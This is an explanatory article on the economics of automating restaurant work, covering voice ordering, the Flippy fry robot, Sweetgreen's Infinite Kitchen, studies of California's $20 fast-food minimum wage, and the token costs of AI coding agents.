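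Happy Cashier's chief executive, Chi Zhang, told Food On Demand that some owners would choose kiosks instead, but argued that customers value talking to a person. Happy Cashier was still operating in New York in 2025, according to Asian Journal's *The Face on the Screen Is Smiling*.

### Why Chick-fil-A keeps people

Chick-fil-A has decided not to use AI to take drive-through orders, although it is exploring the technology for other work. Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, says hospitality is too important to hand over to AI. Employees often walk along the line of cars with tablets, taking orders and directing traffic. Alex Susskind, a Cornell University professor who studies restaurants, told Sataua that this contact makes the wait more tolerable.

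Intouch Insight's 2025 figures are consistent with that. Chick-fil-A had the slowest visits of 13 chains, at just over seven minutes, but 98% of shoppers were satisfied and 93% found the staff friendly, compared with averages of 91% and 78%. It also had the longest queues, averaging 2.7 cars ahead of each shopper, and the shortest time per car. Its order-takers therefore have less idle time than most, so voice AI would save more hours of work there than in a quiet restaurant, which would favour adopting it if wages were the only consideration.

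Replacing the order-taker may not drive customers away, even though friendly service and customer satisfaction often go together. In the mid-2025 visits, shoppers rated AI locations as less friendly than average, at 72%, but 97% were satisfied. Intouch Insight suggests that novelty may have helped.

A small loss of business would be enough to make Chick-fil-A's choice pay. For the restaurant with 100,000 orders a year, a voice system that needed staff to step in on 3% of orders would save about $18,500 a year after its fee if labour cost $20 an hour. If each order leaves $6 after ingredients, losing about 3,100 orders a year, roughly 3% of the total, would cancel that saving.

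## Kitchen robots: Flippy and the Infinite Kitchen

Restaurant chains have also tried machines that cook food or assemble meals. A supplier of ordering software can add another restaurant at little extra cost, but each kitchen robot needs its own motors, frame and repair visits. Flippy, which runs a fry station, and the Infinite Kitchen, which fills salad bowls, show how hard it can be to find enough work for a robot to cover those costs.

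### What Flippy does and what it leaves to people

The first version of Flippy, a robot made by Miso Robotics, flipped burgers. According to the company's *1-A POS* (2026), an offering document for investors, it moved Flippy to the fryer because even busy restaurants cook only a modest number of burgers a day, while many serve fries with almost everything. A camera identifies the food in the robot's input bins, and software decides what to cook first and for how long. An arm on an overhead rail then lowers each basket into the oil and lifts it out.

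When the hamburger chain White Castle first tested Flippy, people had to stand on both sides of the robot to load raw food and unload cooked food, according to Fox Business' *'Flippy' the robotic fry cook gets an upgrade*. The next version filled its own baskets. HR Dive visited a White Castle in Illinois that was using it in 2022. The fry station there had previously needed two people. With Flippy, one still put frozen food into the machine, while the other moved to the drive-through. White Castle used the freed hours to speed up service instead of cutting its payroll.

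### The rental fee and the fry cook's hours

HR Dive reported that Miso charged $5,000 for installation and $3,000 a month in 2022, while Fortune (2022) put the monthly fee at $3,500. *Meet your new robot fry cooks* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a fee of about $5,000 a month, which Miso's chief executive, Rich Hull, said was less than the cost of the equivalent worker.

Whether Hull is right depends on how long the fryer runs. HR Dive assumed that a restaurant needs someone at the baskets for four hours around each busy period, or 12 hours a day with three busy periods and eight with two. But the cook may not be busy for all of that time. In a paid advertisement on Barchart, Miso reports 5 million baskets over 200,000 hours of operation, or about 25 an hour. It says the robot can fry up to 120 an hour, twice as many as a person. At 60 baskets an hour, a person would fry 25 in 25 minutes, so a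 12-hour day at the fryer may include only five hours of frying.

| Hours saved per day | Break-even wage at $3,000 a month (2022) | Break-even wage at $5,000 a month (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $8.20 | $13.70 |
| 8 | $12.30 | $20.50 |
| 5 | $19.70 | $32.90 |

An average part-time worker in leisure and hospitality costs $17.21 an hour, not counting hiring and training. Miso puts staff turnover at 144% a year, and Rogelberg cites a cost of about $2,700 for each worker replaced. At a station that runs 12 hours a day, or about two full-time jobs, turnover adds roughly $1.90 an hour. With that included, Flippy is clearly cheaper than a part-time cook for 12 hours a day and slightly more expensive for eight. It is much more expensive if the cook would otherwise pack fries or wash dishes between baskets, because Flippy then saves only the five hours of frying. The 25-basket average probably includes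 quiet hours and older, slower robots, so a busy restaurant could do better.

Nearly four fifths of the net benefit that Miso Robotics claims for Flippy comes from extra profit through faster service and less wasted food. In its press release *High Turnover and Dangerous* (2025), Miso puts the cost of a fry station at $86,000 a year and claims that Flippy cuts its labour cost by 89%. That would save about $76,500 a year, or $16,500 after the $60,000 fee. Miso also claims over $5,000 a month in extra profit. Adding this to the labour saving after the fee gives about $76,500 a year, close to the $75,000 per restaurant that Miso advertises. Miso attributes these results to a third-party study that it does not name.

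Faster frying raises sales only when customers are waiting for fries, which may happen often in a sports arena. Miso has installed a Flippy in an NBA basketball team's arena. In Republic's *Third Generation's the Charm*, a promotional interview, Hull says such a kitchen has 90 minutes to make its entire day's sales. Even with 200 events a year, the robot would run for only 300 hours and its break-even wage would be $200 an hour, so it could pay for itself there only by increasing food sales.

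### What each robot cost Miso

Miso had 14 robots in use at the end of 2025, down from 17 two years earlier. White Castle had planned to have them in nearly a third of its restaurants by the end of 2023, which would have been well over 100 restaurants. CaliBurger, another hamburger chain, gave up three robots in late 2024, and Jack in the Box ended its trial of a single robot in November 2025. Hull told Rogelberg that Miso had been busy developing a third version, designed for wider use. But if each robot really added $75,000 a year to a restaurant's profit, White Castle would have had strong reason to install more of them sooner.

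Miso Robotics had revenue of $514,798 in 2025, according to its annual report, *Form C-AR* (2026). Its cost of goods sold (the direct cost of supplying its products) was $1,426,907. Divided by 14 robots, that is about $37,000 of revenue and $102,000 of cost per robot.

These averages are rough because the number of robots changed during the year. Miso reported 20 locations in a June 2025 announcement on Business Wire, and dividing by 20 instead gives about $26,000 of revenue and $71,000 of cost per location. The cost figure includes parts for new machines, staff time for assembly and repairs, and a share of the rent on Miso's premises, so some of it paid for robots that would bring in fees later. Miso's direct costs alone still exceeded its revenue, however many robots are used in the average.

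The annual fee has to cover Miso's costs without exceeding what the restaurant gains. A restaurant that saves 12 hours of work a day at $17.21 an hour saves about $75,000 a year, so it has no reason to pay more than that unless the robot also increases its sales. If supplying the robot costs Miso $102,000 a year, no fee can suit both companies. If it costs $71,000, a fee of $73,000 would work, but the $60,000 that Miso charges would not. A restaurant can therefore rent a robot for less than a cook's pay even when the robot costs more in total than the cook, because Miso's investors pay the difference between the fee and Miso's costs.

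Those investors had put $19.1 million into a single share offering by the end of 2025, about 37 times Miso's revenue for the year. The offering document warns of substantial doubt that the company can stay in business. According to Hull, a restaurant can now start without an upfront payment and will own its Flippy at the end of a long contract, but if Miso closed, the restaurant would still need someone to repair the robot and update its software.

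Renting out its robots also leaves Miso with the risk that they become obsolete. In 2025, the company agreed to pay $740,000 to end one equipment lease, and the auction of the leased equipment raised about $80,000. Obsolete stock that had cost Miso about $125,000 sold for less than $7,000. Miso was paying 25% interest on another lease. Over five years, that rate makes the yearly cost of equipment about 40% higher than at 10%.

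Flippy's monthly fee has risen even though its hardware has become cheaper. Hull told Rogelberg that a Flippy arm cost $80,000 to produce five years ago and costs 80% less today, or about $16,000. Republic's *AI and robot modernization is coming to your favorite restaurants* (2026), a promotional article on a site that sells Miso's shares, says this brought the fee down to $5,000 a month. But the fee was $3,000 or $3,500 in 2022. Restaurants no longer have to pay for installation upfront, which explains only a little of the increase. The earlier fee probably didn't cover the cost of supplying the robot, much of which comes from labor and repairs.

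Miso could spread the cost of engineers, software and support over more robots. If each additional robot cost $20,000 a year to supply, Miso would keep $40,000 of the fee. Its revenue and net loss of $19.5 million imply total costs of about $20 million in 2025, so it would need around 500 robots to cover them. Even White Castle's full plan would provide less than a quarter of those. Miso would need fewer if it cut research and marketing, but that could make it harder to improve the robot or find customers.

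### How many bowls the Infinite Kitchen has to fill

Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, told Rogelberg that restaurants benefit fully from robots only if they redesign the whole kitchen around them. Such a redesign doesn't guarantee success. Kernel, a vegan restaurant in Manhattan built around a robot arm, closed within a year and reopened as a sandwich shop with more human workers.

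Sweetgreen, a US salad chain, bought the robotics company Spyce for about $70 million in 2021 and opened its first restaurant with Spyce's Infinite Kitchen in 2023. The machine turns each bowl on a turntable while dropping in the ingredients the customer ordered. People still wash, chop and cook the ingredients, refill the machine, finish some dishes and hand over the food.

The figure for the machine's speed in *Marc Lore's robots make 500 burrito bowls an hour* (Gerut, 2026) comes from Lore, whose company Wonder now owns the technology. Lore guessed that one person could make 30 bowls an hour, or perhaps 45. RetailWire's *See Chipotle's New Robots That Can Crank Out Nearly 200 Burrito Bowls* (2023) gives a lower range of 20 to 30.

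The Infinite Kitchen cost about $500,000 per restaurant, including development and installation. At 10% interest over ten years, that comes to about $81,000 a year. Sweetgreen does not publish the cost of upkeep. If upkeep is 10% of the price a year, as for the hypothetical machine in the first section, the total is about $131,000 a year, or $360 a day. The table shows how many bowls a day the machine would have to fill to save that much in labour costs, using the average cost of a part-time and a full-time worker in leisure and hospitality.

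| Labour cost per hour | If a person makes 20 bowls an hour | If a person makes 30 | If a person makes 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17.21 | 420 bowls a day | 630 | 940 |
| $27.95 | 260 bowls a day | 390 | 580 |

An average Sweetgreen restaurant probably sells around 400 bowls a day. The chain's 2025 revenue of $679.5 million works out at about $2.6 million per restaurant, or $7,100 a day, which is 355 to 475 bowls at $15 to $20 each. If people make 30 bowls an hour, the machine roughly breaks even at the higher wage and loses money at the lower one. If they make 45, Lore's upper estimate, it loses money at either wage because it saves less labour when workers are faster.

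The figures in the table depend just as much on the assumptions about the machine. If finishing a bowl takes a quarter of the time needed to make one by hand, every figure rises by a third. If the machine lasts five years instead of ten, every figure rises by nearly 40%.

At 500 bowls an hour, the machine could fill a day's 400 bowls in 48 minutes. Its speed is useful mainly at lunchtime. A restaurant that gets 100 orders in an hour would need three or four people to fill the bowls by hand, whereas the machine would take 12 minutes. Counting only the time spent filling bowls can understate the saving, because a restaurant also pays people while they wait for customers. If the machine replaces three people for two rush hours and one person for the other ten hours of the day, it saves 16 hours of paid work, and the break-even wage is $22.50. Counting only the 13.3 hours needed to fill 400 bowls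 by hand, at 30 an hour, gives a break-even wage of $27.

### Whether the early profits came from the machine

Sweetgreen's first results were much better than this calculation suggests. Rogelberg (2024), in *Sweetgreen beats 'sad desk salad' vibes to soar above fast-food competitors*, reported that restaurants with the machine had a 28% profit margin in the first quarter of 2024, ten percentage points above the company average. On yearly sales of $2.6 million, ten points come to $260,000 a year, enough to recover the $500,000 in about two years.

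Labour saved on filling bowls could explain only part of that gap. If a restaurant makes 400 bowls a day and each worker fills 30 an hour, the saving is between $84,000 and $136,000 a year at the two wage levels, or three to five points of margin. Even if each worker filled only 20 an hour and earned the higher wage, the saving would be less than eight points. The machine may have helped in other ways. Sweetgreen's chief executive, Jonathan Neman, credited it with more consistent portions, fewer mistakes and better staff retention. Measuring portions reduces food waste, and faster service can bring in more customers.

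The choice of restaurants could explain the rest. Only a handful had the machine, all in the suburbs, while the company average included city-centre sites that may have had higher rents or fewer customers. The restaurants with the machine were also new, and people may have visited out of curiosity about it. The fairest comparison available is with similar restaurants nearby, which Infinite Kitchen locations outsold by 10% in late 2023. That helps rule out regional differences, but it covers sales, not profit, and comes from two pilot restaurants. Sweetgreen planned to add the machine to three or four existing restaurants in 2024, which would be a better test because the site stays the same before and after.

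The 28% also leaves out the cost of the machine itself, because Sweetgreen calculates restaurant-level profit before depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the price of equipment over its life. The purchase price works out to $81,000 a year, or about three points of margin. Assuming upkeep is already among the restaurant's costs, the Infinite Kitchen pays for itself if it caused at least three of the ten points. That seems plausible, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

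### Falling sales and the sale to Wonder

In 2025, sales at Sweetgreen restaurants open for at least 13 months fell by 7.9%, and the restaurant-level profit margin fell from 19.6% to 15.2%. These declines are weak evidence against the Infinite Kitchen because only about a tenth of the restaurants had one. Even a ten-point margin advantage in each of those would have raised the company's overall margin by only about one point.

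Lower sales make the machine harder to justify. Fast Casual's *Sweetgreen sales slip again in Q3, October comps turn positive* (2026) reports that Sweetgreen expects sales to fall by about another 5.5% in 2026. If prices held steady, a restaurant that followed the trend would go from 460 bowls a day in 2024 to 400 in 2026. If people make 30 bowls an hour, the machine's break-even wage would rise from about $23.50 to $27.

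In November 2025, Sweetgreen agreed to sell Spyce to Wonder, which prepares food from many restaurant brands in shared kitchens and delivers it. The price was $186.4 million, with $100 million in cash and the rest in Wonder shares, and the sale closed on 29 December. Sweetgreen can still buy Infinite Kitchens at cost plus about 5% (Restaurant Business, *Sweetgreen to sell Spyce technology company to Wonder for $186.4M*), but it no longer pays for the engineers who develop them.

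Sweetgreen had reasons to sell even if it still believed in the machine. Its cash had fallen from $215 million to $89 million during 2025, so it had good reason to raise money. Neman also argued that Wonder would invest more in the technology and make it cheaper. With fewer than 300 restaurants, and machines in about 30 of them, Sweetgreen was a small chain to carry a robotics company's costs.

Sales at established restaurants fell by 6.4% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, kept customers away. Fast Casual also reports that the restaurant-level margin fell to 10.4%, from 13.1% a year earlier, mostly because of lower sales and higher labour costs. Sales growth turned positive in October. Some customers were switching from bowls to wraps, which could reduce use of the machine, since a person presumably still has to roll the wraps.

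Sweetgreen now expects to open about ten net new restaurants in 2026, instead of the 15 it had planned, and half as many in 2027. Roughly half of the 2026 restaurants will have the Infinite Kitchen. If the machine reliably added ten points of margin, the company would have reason to put it in all of them. Installing it in half suggests that it suits only some sites, or that Sweetgreen has too little money to spend an extra $500,000 on each.

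### Wonder's attempt to find more work for the machine

At a conference in June, Lore said that 32 Sweetgreen restaurants had the machine and that a Wonder kitchen would get its first in July, Gerut reports. Wonder plans 50 to 100 installations in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Wonder's Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line* (2026). Wonder had about 80 locations when it agreed to buy Spyce, so 100 installations would require new kitchens as well as a machine in nearly every existing one.

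Spread over 100 machines, the $186.4 million purchase price would be nearly $1.9 million each, almost four times the cost of an installation. Over 1,000 machines, it would be about $186,000 each. Wonder therefore needs far more machines than it plans for 2027, or large savings in each kitchen, to recover what it paid.

Wonder's advantage is that one kitchen serves 26 restaurant brands, so salads, poke and Tex-Mex bowls can all go through the same machine. Lore says three people can run all 26 brands late at night, with one at the hot line, one finishing dishes and one handing orders to drivers. But Wonder also sells steak, pizza and fried chicken, which the Infinite Kitchen can't make. If a third of its orders were bowls, and a worker could fill 30 bowls an hour, a kitchen would need about 1,200 orders a day to justify the machine at a labour cost of $27.95 an hour, or about 1,900 at $17.21.

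If the machine and its upkeep cost half as much, the break-even volume would fall to about 190 bowls a day at the higher wage and 310 at the lower one. An average Sweetgreen restaurant already sells more than either figure. A Wonder kitchen would need 600 to 950 total orders a day to break even.

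## California's $20 fast-food wage

If low pay keeps machines out of restaurants, a sharp rise in pay should lead restaurants to install more of them. California provided a test on 1 April 2024, when it raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. *Early Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Schneider and Harknett, 2024) reports that no state government had ever made a larger increase in one step. Economists have since studied pay, jobs and prices in detail, but there is much less evidence on machines.

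### Who got the raise and how large it was

The law, Assembly Bill 1228, covers counter-service chains with at least 60 restaurants nationwide, including restaurants run by franchisees, the local owners who pay to use a chain's name. More than 500,000 people work at the covered restaurants. Independent restaurants and those with table service stayed on the general state minimum. CBS News (2026) reports that this minimum has since risen to $16.90 and will reach $17.40 in 2027. If the fast-food minimum stays at $20, the gap between the two will then be $2.60, down from $4 originally.

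The legal minimum rose by 25%, but actual pay rose much less because many restaurants already paid more than $16. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20* that the burger chain In-N-Out started workers at $17.50 in 2023, and that San Francisco and Los Angeles had higher local minimums. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, estimates that the law raised fast-food pay by about 7%.

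That average includes small firms that the law doesn't cover. Altiorem's *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*, a summary of Dube's paper, gives a rise of 1% to 2% in the smallest firms and 10% to 12% in those with at least 500 employees. Schneider and Harknett surveyed workers at the covered chains and compared them with workers at the same companies in six other western states. Hourly pay rose by at least $2.50, although about 12% of the Californians still reported earning less than $20.

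An 11% rise to $20 implies a previous wage of about $18. With the employer's payroll tax of 7.65%, the cost of an hour of work would rise from about $19.40 to $21.50. The frying robot Flippy breaks even at $20.50 an hour where it saves eight hours of work a day, so the increase would make it worth renting there. But Flippy was already cheaper than a worker where it saves 12 hours, and it would still cost more where it saves five, so even a large rise in the legal minimum may affect few decisions to automate.

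### Whether jobs fell

Dube reports the effect on jobs as an own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in pay that the law caused. The 32 estimates run from −0.29 to +0.26. With pay up 7%, the lowest estimate implies a 2% fall in employment, or 10,000 jobs in an industry of 500,000, and the highest implies a gain of about 9,000. At an elasticity of −1, workers' total earnings would stay roughly the same because jobs would fall about as fast as pay rose. Even at −0.29, fast-food workers as a group earned more than before, though those who lost work did not.

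Most of the argument concerns two sets of government records, the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI). Dube compared California with 20 states where the federal minimum of $7.25 applies. A simple comparison in the QCEW shows a 1.4% fall in employment. Dube prefers to weight the other states so that together they match California's path before the law. With that weighting, the fall is 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

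Jeffrey Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025) found a more negative effect in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* Between September 2023 and September 2024, fast-food employment in California fell by 2.7% relative to the rest of the country, or 3.2% after adjusting for earlier trends. Their median estimate was a loss of 18,000 jobs. They later revised the paper with Joshua Nguyen as *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, adding the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) and a second year of data.

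Michael Reich's team at the University of California, Berkeley, has found no job losses in its studies, which began in 2024. For the latest study, in April 2026, Reich and Denis Sosinskiy used pay data from Square and Glassdoor, along with phone-location records showing how many workers entered a restaurant each day.

| Study | Records | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Dube, simple comparison | QCEW to September 2025 | −1.4% |
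| Dube, weighted comparison | QCEW to September 2025 | −0.3% |
| Dube, 16 estimates | QWI to December 2024 | −0.6% to +1.7% |
| Clemens and colleagues, after one year | QCEW | −3% |
| Clemens and colleagues, after one year | QWI | −1.5% |
| Clemens and colleagues, after two years | Both | About −3.5% |
| Reich and Sosinskiy | Private pay and phone data | No fall |

### Why the estimates disagree

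The choice of comparison greatly affects the estimate. Dube weights other states to match California's earlier path, which is a sensible precaution. But Idaho makes up 61% of the weighted comparison and Utah another 22%, so the result depends heavily on what happened to restaurants in Idaho afterwards. Clemens and colleagues first compared California with the whole country and then corrected for its earlier trend.

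They also started counting in September 2023, when the governor signed the law. Some employers acted early. In December 2023, two Pizza Hut franchisees announced they would dismiss all their delivery drivers and use services such as DoorDash instead, according to Owen, Ripley-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Eat Big Macs®, Crunchwraps®, and Whoppers®*. A study that started in April 2024 would miss those jobs.

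Some of the fall in QCEW employment may reflect lower turnover rather than fewer jobs. The QCEW counts everyone paid during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so a job is counted twice if one worker leaves and a replacement starts within that period. Before the raise, 25 to 30 of every 100 workers left their jobs in a typical quarter. Dube finds that this number fell by three to six after the raise.

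If pay periods last two weeks and employers replace every leaver at once, this would lower the count by 0.5% to 0.9% without any loss of positions. That could account for much of the 1.4% fall in Dube's simple comparison, but only about a quarter of the 3.5% fall that Clemens and colleagues find after two years. They also find a 3.5% fall in the QWI, using later figures than Dube had, so double counting can't be the main explanation.

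Over a longer period, however, other causes can also affect employment. Rogelberg cites a University of California, Merced, study that found private employment in California fell by 3.1% after the federal government stepped up immigration raids. If the raids affected California's restaurants more than those elsewhere, the minimum wage did not cause all of the two-year decline.

The Berkeley team's phone and payroll data avoid the QCEW's double counting, but private records may not cover a typical set of restaurants. Reich told Stocktonia (2026) that the latest results are "pretty much the same as before", which is true of employment but not of pay or prices. The 2024 study estimated that hourly pay rose 18% and prices rose 3.7%, according to the CalMatters opinion column *California's $20 fast food wage yields higher prices, fewer jobs, more automation*. The 2026 study estimated that weekly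 pay rose 11% and prices rose 1.5%.

If both pay figures were right, hours per worker would have fallen by about 6%, although the two studies used different data. Schneider and Harknett found no drop in weekly hours, but they surveyed workers in the first three months, when many employers may not yet have changed their schedules.

A 3.5% job loss with a 7% rise in pay implies an elasticity of −0.5, which is outside Dube's range. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from no job loss to a loss of 3.5%.

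### Looking for the machines

Even a confirmed loss of jobs would not show that machines had replaced workers, because a restaurant with fewer customers can cut hours without buying any equipment. Pandit (2025), in *Who Pays for Higher Wages?*, studied transactions at ten national chains and found that the law reduced customer visits by 6% to 7% and revenue by about 5%. Restaurants can also install machines without reducing employment, as White Castle did with Flippy.

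The most direct reports of automation come from Owen and colleagues, who interviewed restaurant owners and managers in Santa Cruz in late 2024. Burger King, McDonald's and Taco Bell had all invested in kiosks, and the Taco Bell the researchers visited now took orders only through them. A Burger King in the San Francisco Bay Area had been testing Hi Auto's voice system for two months, and its managers said the purpose was to replace one worker per shift. Hi Auto said interest in its system had risen sharply since April 2024.

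The team later extended the work to more than 100 restaurants. UC Santa Cruz's *Exploring the potential impacts of California's minimum wage for fast food workers* (2026) reports that labour hours fell by nearly 12% at 18 McDonald's restaurants in the Central Valley, the equivalent of 62 full-time jobs. At one Burger King franchisee's restaurants, average staffing fell from 61 hours a day to 48.

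Neither figure separates the effect of machines from that of lower sales, tighter schedules or cuts in overtime. Voice ordering alone could hardly explain the 13 hours lost at Burger King, since listening to drive-through orders takes only about 4.6 hours a day at a restaurant with 100,000 orders a year. The researchers had no comparison group. Chains were adding kiosks and voice AI in other states too, so some of these machines would probably have reached California without the $20 wage. Kiosk suppliers told Food on Demand that California had the highest demand, but it is also the most populous state.

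Owen and colleagues criticise the 2024 Berkeley paper for leaving automation out. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to the studies that found job losses. To settle whether the higher wage led to more automation, researchers would need to count kiosks and voice systems before and after April 2024, both in California restaurants and in similar ones elsewhere.

### McDonald's kiosks and factory robots

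Such a count exists for earlier minimum-wage increases. Ashenfelter and Jurajda (2021), in *Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through*, surveyed most US McDonald's restaurants by phone every year from 2016 to 2020, a period with many state and local increases. They began asking about touchscreen ordering in 2017, when 20% of the restaurants had it. By 2020, 73% did.

The researchers tested whether a restaurant was more likely to get kiosks after its local minimum wage went up. In the year-by-year estimates, kiosks arrived slightly later where minimum wages had risen more. Over the whole decade from 2010, they found no relationship. The result is precise enough to rule out an increase in kiosk adoption of more than about 0.6 percentage points for each 10% rise in the minimum wage.

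Kiosks may already have been cheap enough to buy at the old wage. Owen and colleagues put the price at $5,000 or more. A $5,000 kiosk costs about $1,800 a year, assuming 10% interest, a five-year life and yearly upkeep of a tenth of the price. It pays for itself if it saves 19 minutes of paid work a day at $16 an hour, or 15 minutes at $20. Software and installation would raise both figures, but kiosks would still be worth buying for a busy restaurant at either wage.

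The type of task also matters. In a 2019 study cited by Ashenfelter and Jurajda, Aaronson and Phelan used minimum-wage increases to see which low-wage jobs were vulnerable to technology. They found that technology could replace people in routine mental tasks but perhaps not in routine manual ones. Taking an order is probably a routine mental task and working a fryer a routine manual one, which is consistent with ordering systems spreading faster than kitchen robots.

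Factories did respond to higher minimum wages. In *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) linked imports of industrial robots to census records of US manufacturing plants from 1992 to 2021. They compared similar firms on either side of state borders with different minimum wages. A 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average. If two plants in 100 would otherwise have adopted robots, that increase would bring the number to about 2.16, so the effect adds few robots where they are rare.

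When local wages go up, a restaurant can often raise prices more easily than a factory can, because the restaurant's nearest competitors mostly face the same increase, while the factory's customers can often buy the same product from another state.

### Higher prices and fewer customers

California's $20 fast-food minimum wage had raised restaurant prices by 3.3% to 3.6% by December 2024, according to *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). The study compared official price indices for four metropolitan areas in the state with those for 17 elsewhere. Grocery prices, which the law should not have affected, showed no such difference.

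Those indices include restaurants with table service, which the law doesn't cover. Clemens and colleagues think that some of these restaurants also raised prices, and that fast-food restaurants changed the quality of their food and how they made it. Reich's lower figure of 1.5% comes from menu prices on the delivery service DoorDash. He reasons that labour is about 30% of a restaurant's costs, so an 11% pay rise adds roughly 3% to costs, and that customers pay about half of that increase.

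Ashenfelter and Jurajda found that McDonald's passed on more than that. When the minimum wage rose 10%, the price of a Big Mac rose 1.4%, enough to cover between 70% and all of the added labour cost. At the same rate, a 25% wage increase would raise the price by about 3%, close to what Clemens and colleagues found in California.

If a kiosk costs less than a cashier, the owner gains by installing it, whatever the restaurant charges for a burger. But an owner who has protected profits by raising prices can put off the expense and disruption of new equipment.

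Higher prices can also reduce the labor that automation saves by driving customers away. If 6.5% fewer customers come, a voice system with a flat fee saves 6.5% fewer hours of work, and its break-even wage rises by about 7%. That would cancel all of the added incentive to automate from a 7% pay rise, and more than half of it from an 11% rise. Reich disputes that customers react so strongly, arguing that spending falls by a smaller percentage than prices rise. If he is right, most of the incentive remains.

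### Workers who stay longer

Higher pay also makes people less likely to quit, which reduces the cost of hiring and training. Dube found a drop of three to six departures per 100 workers each quarter, or 12 to 24 a year. Rogelberg cites a figure from Cornell University's hotel school that puts the average cost of replacing a fast-food worker at $5,864, though her article on Flippy cited about $2,700. For a job of 25 hours a week, the saving is between 25 cents and $1.10 an hour. That offsets between a tenth and just over two fifths of a $2.50 raise.

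When workers stay longer, the full labour cost rises by less than the wage, so fewer machines become worth buying. Suppliers of voice AI and kitchen robots also advertise lower staff turnover as a benefit, but this is worth less to a restaurant whose workers already stay longer.

Easier recruitment weakens another reason to automate. An owner who would have bought a machine because nobody would take the job at $16 may be able to fill it at $20. One Burger King franchisee received five times as many applications in August 2024 as a year earlier, although new recruitment software had made its jobs easier to find. Schneider and Harknett also found signs that understaffing had eased.

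This also helps explain how a minimum wage can rise without reducing employment. An employer may leave jobs empty because raising pay to attract new workers would mean raising it for existing ones too. Once the law requires the higher wage for everyone, filling those jobs no longer raises existing workers' pay. *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* (Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues, 2023) found the same combination of fewer departures and no job losses when minimum wages rose to $15 over seven years.

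### Technology chosen for the whole country

A franchisee in California usually can't design its own ordering system, because the chain chooses or approves equipment that has to work with its menu, tills and app across the country. If California has a tenth of a chain's restaurants, an 11% pay rise there increases the chain's average pay by only about 1%, which may not be enough to change a national decision.

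Chains may want machines for reasons other than wages. A McDonald's spokeswoman said customers tended to place larger orders at kiosks, and another executive said the kiosks either had no effect on staffing or increased it, according to Reason magazine. McDonald's has an interest in saying this while critics accuse it of replacing workers, but its claims are consistent with kiosks spreading at similar rates in places with high and low minimum wages.

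National decisions also make the effect of California's law harder to detect. The patent study of 41 countries found that machine makers respond to pay across all the markets they sell to. If higher wages in California led a supplier to improve its voice system, or a chain to introduce one sooner, restaurants in Idaho and Texas would get it too. A comparison between states would then show no difference, even though California's raise had helped bring machines to all of them.

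## AI coding agents priced against an engineer's hour

A fast-food worker in California costs about $21.50 an hour, and a software engineer costs about $120. A coding agent, which reads a program's files, edits them and runs tests, can therefore cost far more to run than a kiosk and still be cheaper than the engineer whose work it does. Because a rented agent needs little installation, whether it saves money again depends mainly on running cost, failed attempts and review time.

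### Why agents use so many tokens

After each action in a task, the software around a language model sends it the whole history again, because the model retains nothing between steps. This history, which engineers call the context, includes the original request, the files the model has opened, the test results and its earlier replies. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, compares the context's growth to a snowball.

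Suppliers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Suppose each step of a task adds 2,000 tokens to the context. Over 50 steps, the model reads

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens

although the history contains only 100,000 different ones. A task with twice as many steps takes about four times as much reading, or 10.1 million tokens.

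Caching lowers this cost because the supplier stores the context it has already processed and charges less when the model rereads it. If new tokens cost $3 per million and cached tokens cost a tenth of that, the input for the 50 steps costs about $1.04 instead of $7.65. Rereading still accounts for 71% of the $1.04.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens eight language models used on real software problems. Each model ran in the same agent program, OpenHands, and tried each of the 500 problems in the SWE-bench Verified test four times without human help, for a total of 16,000 runs. Each problem is a fault or request reported to a software project, with tests that show whether a repair works.

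On average, an agent run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation with a model about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single question about code. Input tokens made up most of the difference. In a closer study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached context was the largest expense in every phase of the work, from planning to final checks, even though each output token cost far more than a cached one.

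Agents are better value than the thousandfold difference in tokens suggests. Most of the extra tokens are cached and therefore cheap, so the difference in dollars should be smaller. An agent also attempts the whole job, including writing and testing the fix, which a conversation leaves to the programmer.

### How well anyone can predict the bill

The same agent can cost very different amounts to run on the same problem. In the 16,000 runs, the most expensive of a model's four attempts at a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next and then levelled off, while the agents reopened and re-edited the same files more often as cost rose.

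Models also used more tokens on problems they could not solve. Bai and colleagues compared 230 problems that all eight models solved with 100 that none solved. GPT-5 used up to half a million more tokens on the unsolved problems, and Kimi-K2 used about two million more. The agents could not reliably recognise when a problem was beyond them and stop.

Programmers' estimates of difficulty are only a rough guide to cost. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour, and 11% of the problems in the over-an-hour group used fewer tokens than the average under-15-minute problem.

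Bai and colleagues then asked each agent to inspect the code and estimate its token use before starting. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, which means the estimates explained only about 15% of the variation. All the models underestimated their use. GPT-5.2's estimates cost less than 6% as much as doing the task, but those from two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the task itself.

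One of the researchers, Jiaxin Pei, told Smith that this is the main obstacle to charging for an agent's results instead of its tokens. It matters less to a firm with hundreds of repairs to make, because high and low bills average out. A firm can also stop any attempt that exceeds a set amount. The most expensive attempts were no more accurate, so a sensible limit should prevent few successes.

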